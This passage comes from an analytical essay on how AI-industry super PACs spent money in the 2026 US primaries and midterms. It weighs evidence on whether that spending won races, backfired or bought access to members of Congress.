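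Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had kept a prominent supporter of regulation out of Congress, but Lasher was not an opponent of AI rules and had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First achieved less, despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival.

The result cannot show how many votes the advertisements changed, because both networks were advertising at once and voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates. Bores said afterward that the money had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also reported, the day after the primary, that industry money had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

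Sledge suggests this race persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October but still had about $34 million available.

### The South Carolina Senate race

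Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, the most they spent on any competitive race in November. Nearly half came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network set up to support candidates who favor data centers. Building the Future began advertising in mid-October, and Transformer lists no spending by it on any other candidate.

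Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Graham would have faced a difficult election even without the industry's help.

The nickname connected Graham to a position many voters disliked. Rouhandeh cites a September CNN poll in which more than three-quarters of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth, and reports that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their communities. Republicans in Congress also viewed data centers more favorably than Democrats did, averaging 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale against 1.97. Voters who opposed data centers therefore had a reason to reject Graham regardless of who paid for her advertisements.

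### What the advertisements said

Many of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. One advertisement supported Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, without mentioning AI. Names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC also did not indicate to viewers that the sponsors' main interest was AI policy.

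A super PAC that wants to elect an ally can campaign on whatever issue will win votes, rather than its own, and hope the new member of Congress remembers who helped. Election results are therefore a poor guide to public opinion on AI policy, because voters may not have known where their chosen candidate stood on it.

Think Big was already using this approach before the verdicts. In the Illinois primary, held a week before the New Mexico verdict, it spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse L. Jackson and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean. Fortune (2026) described the results of technology-backed spending in the state's House primaries as mixed.

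Both networks were also active in state politics. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, describes spending from both sides of the regulation debate. In Florida, where legislators were considering AI rules, Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Republican Byron Donalds for governor (WYSU, 2026). Meta focused its spending on state races and had separate committees for Texas and Illinois. Its committees backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI bills or limits on data centers.

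### California

Meta gave its California committee the full $20 million in 2025, before either jury reached a verdict. The committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

Meta was a minor backer of Becerra. Groups representing doctors, contractors and labor unions spent more than $13 million on his behalf, according to El Reportero (2026). Outside groups spent over $79 million before the June primary, more than double the amount for the entire 2018 general election. Becerra's success in that primary is therefore weak evidence of what Meta's money could do.

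Google is known to have spent money on lobbying as well as elections, and the two should not be added together. Route Fifty (2026) reported in March that Google had spent more than $3.5 million lobbying on technology in California. Much of that lobbying must have come before the Los Angeles verdict.

Some technology executives had aims in California unrelated to child safety. In *Tech Bet Big on California*, columnist Erika D. Smith (2026) writes that Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen openly wanted to weaken labor unions' influence. She also calls Big Tech the clear loser of the June primary, but this is an opinion published while officials were still counting ballots, and it groups together many donors with different goals.

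### Win counts and safe seats

Committees like to publish their win rates. Leading the Future's candidates won all three of the Republican House primaries it entered in Texas and North Carolina on 3 March, and it spent at least $500,000 on each race. It then pledged $1.5 million for three more Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News reported that all three were running in reliably Republican districts and that Trump had endorsed two of them.

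A political committee can inflate its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats. If it backs 45 certain winners and five candidates in close races, it can lose all five close races and still report a win rate of 90 percent. That rate is almost no evidence of whether the committee's money helped anyone win.

A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. By White's slightly different count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing efforts.

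A seat that is safe in November can still have a close primary. In a strongly Republican district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so money may matter more there than in the general election. Leading the Future's early wins could therefore be real successes, provided its candidates were not already far ahead. A useful count of its wins would include only races that were in doubt when the group spent its money.

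Stan reports that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. That makes the spending weaker evidence of influence, though it may still have earned goodwill from candidates who were going to win anyway.

### Did the money backfire?

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. These results show that the money often failed, but not that it backfired by driving away votes the candidates would otherwise have won.

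Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of the campaign group Make the Road Action make the boldest claim that the spending backfired, in an In These Times article titled *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. They list candidates who took technology money and lost, including Pennsylvania Republicans Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan, and calculate that about half the incumbents who took money from the data company Palantir lost.

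Their list doesn't show that the donations did harm, because it doesn't compare those incumbents with others who faced equally difficult races but took no such money. Donors often give to incumbents in trouble. For example, Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican who received $146,751 from AI companies and executives, lost a seat rated as leaning Democratic, according to Citation Needed. The national swing against Republicans could explain many of these defeats.

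A good year for Democrats can't explain one case on the list. Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat whom the article describes as pro-tech, lost to a progressive challenger in what it calls an "AI proxy battle". But voters could have rejected him over his record or other issues, and one race doesn't establish a pattern.

There is better evidence that opponents turned the money into a campaign issue. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Estimated spending reached $60 million. In North Carolina, one advertisement attacked Republican Laurie Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC.

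The Tech Oversight Project argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message without first testing it on voters. The inference is fair, but the group campaigns against the companies and published its analysis before the election. Many of the advertisements it counted were also about data centers and living costs rather than the industry's political donations. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which suggests that much of the hostility would have existed without super PACs.

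The industry's own doubts about its spending are perhaps the most telling evidence that it didn't work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. According to Llerena and Oshiro, Leading the Future pulled back shortly before the election because it feared its support would hurt candidates. The group could have been wrong, but it had access to private polling and a strong interest in believing the money helped.

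Research on political advertising gives reason to doubt that the money had a large effect in either direction. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that, on average, campaign contact and advertising changed almost no votes in general elections. Few of those experiments tested television, and none involved a sponsor as unpopular as the AI industry in 2026.

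### What donors get

Even if the advertisements persuade nobody, a donor may still benefit if donations help them get meetings in Congress. Kalla and Broockman ran the first randomized field experiment on whether they do, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016).

An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a random third of the offices that the visitors were local donors and the rest only that they were local constituents. The requests were otherwise the same, so a difference in the responses could be attributed to whether the offices were told that the visitors were donors.

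Members of Congress or their chiefs of staff attended 12.5 percent of the time when the office knew it would be meeting donors, and 2.4 percent of the time when it did not. Counting other senior staff, the figures were about 19 percent and 5.5 percent, so knowing that the visitors were donors made a meeting with a senior official more than three times as likely.

The experiment leaves the exact size of the effect uncertain, because members and chiefs of staff attended meetings in only eight offices in one group and three in the other. It also measured meetings, not votes or changes to a bill. The visitors were ordinary donors, while super PACs cannot give money to candidates. A member of Congress might treat a group that spent $1 million on independent advertisements even better than a small donor, but the experiment did not test that.

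Access could help a company more than adding a few points to a candidate's total in a close race. A safe incumbent will still be in Congress when it votes on AI preemption, and their staff may be more willing to take a call from a group that helped. Super PACs can also influence members they never spend against. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 losses weakened that fear.

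Campaign Legal Center argues that large donors influence who wins elections and what officials do in office. The access experiment supports part of that argument, but the failure of AI preemption in Congress shows that access does not guarantee donors the policy they want.

### How the committees defend their spending

Both networks say they are spending to support candidates who share their views, which is legal. Leading the Future spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Axios in July that the group would keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said its money showed that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy.

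That defense is sound on the right to spend. The Supreme Court struck down limits on independent spending by individuals in 1976 and by companies in 2010. A candidate attacked by one network can also benefit from the other, as Bores did. Tech workers also backed a newer super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, but it had nearly $400,000 on hand at the end of June, compared with Leading the Future's $31.5 million.

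Complaints about secrecy are harder to answer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's investigation, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. Public First faces a different complaint because most of its super PACs' money came through a nonprofit that does not name its donors.
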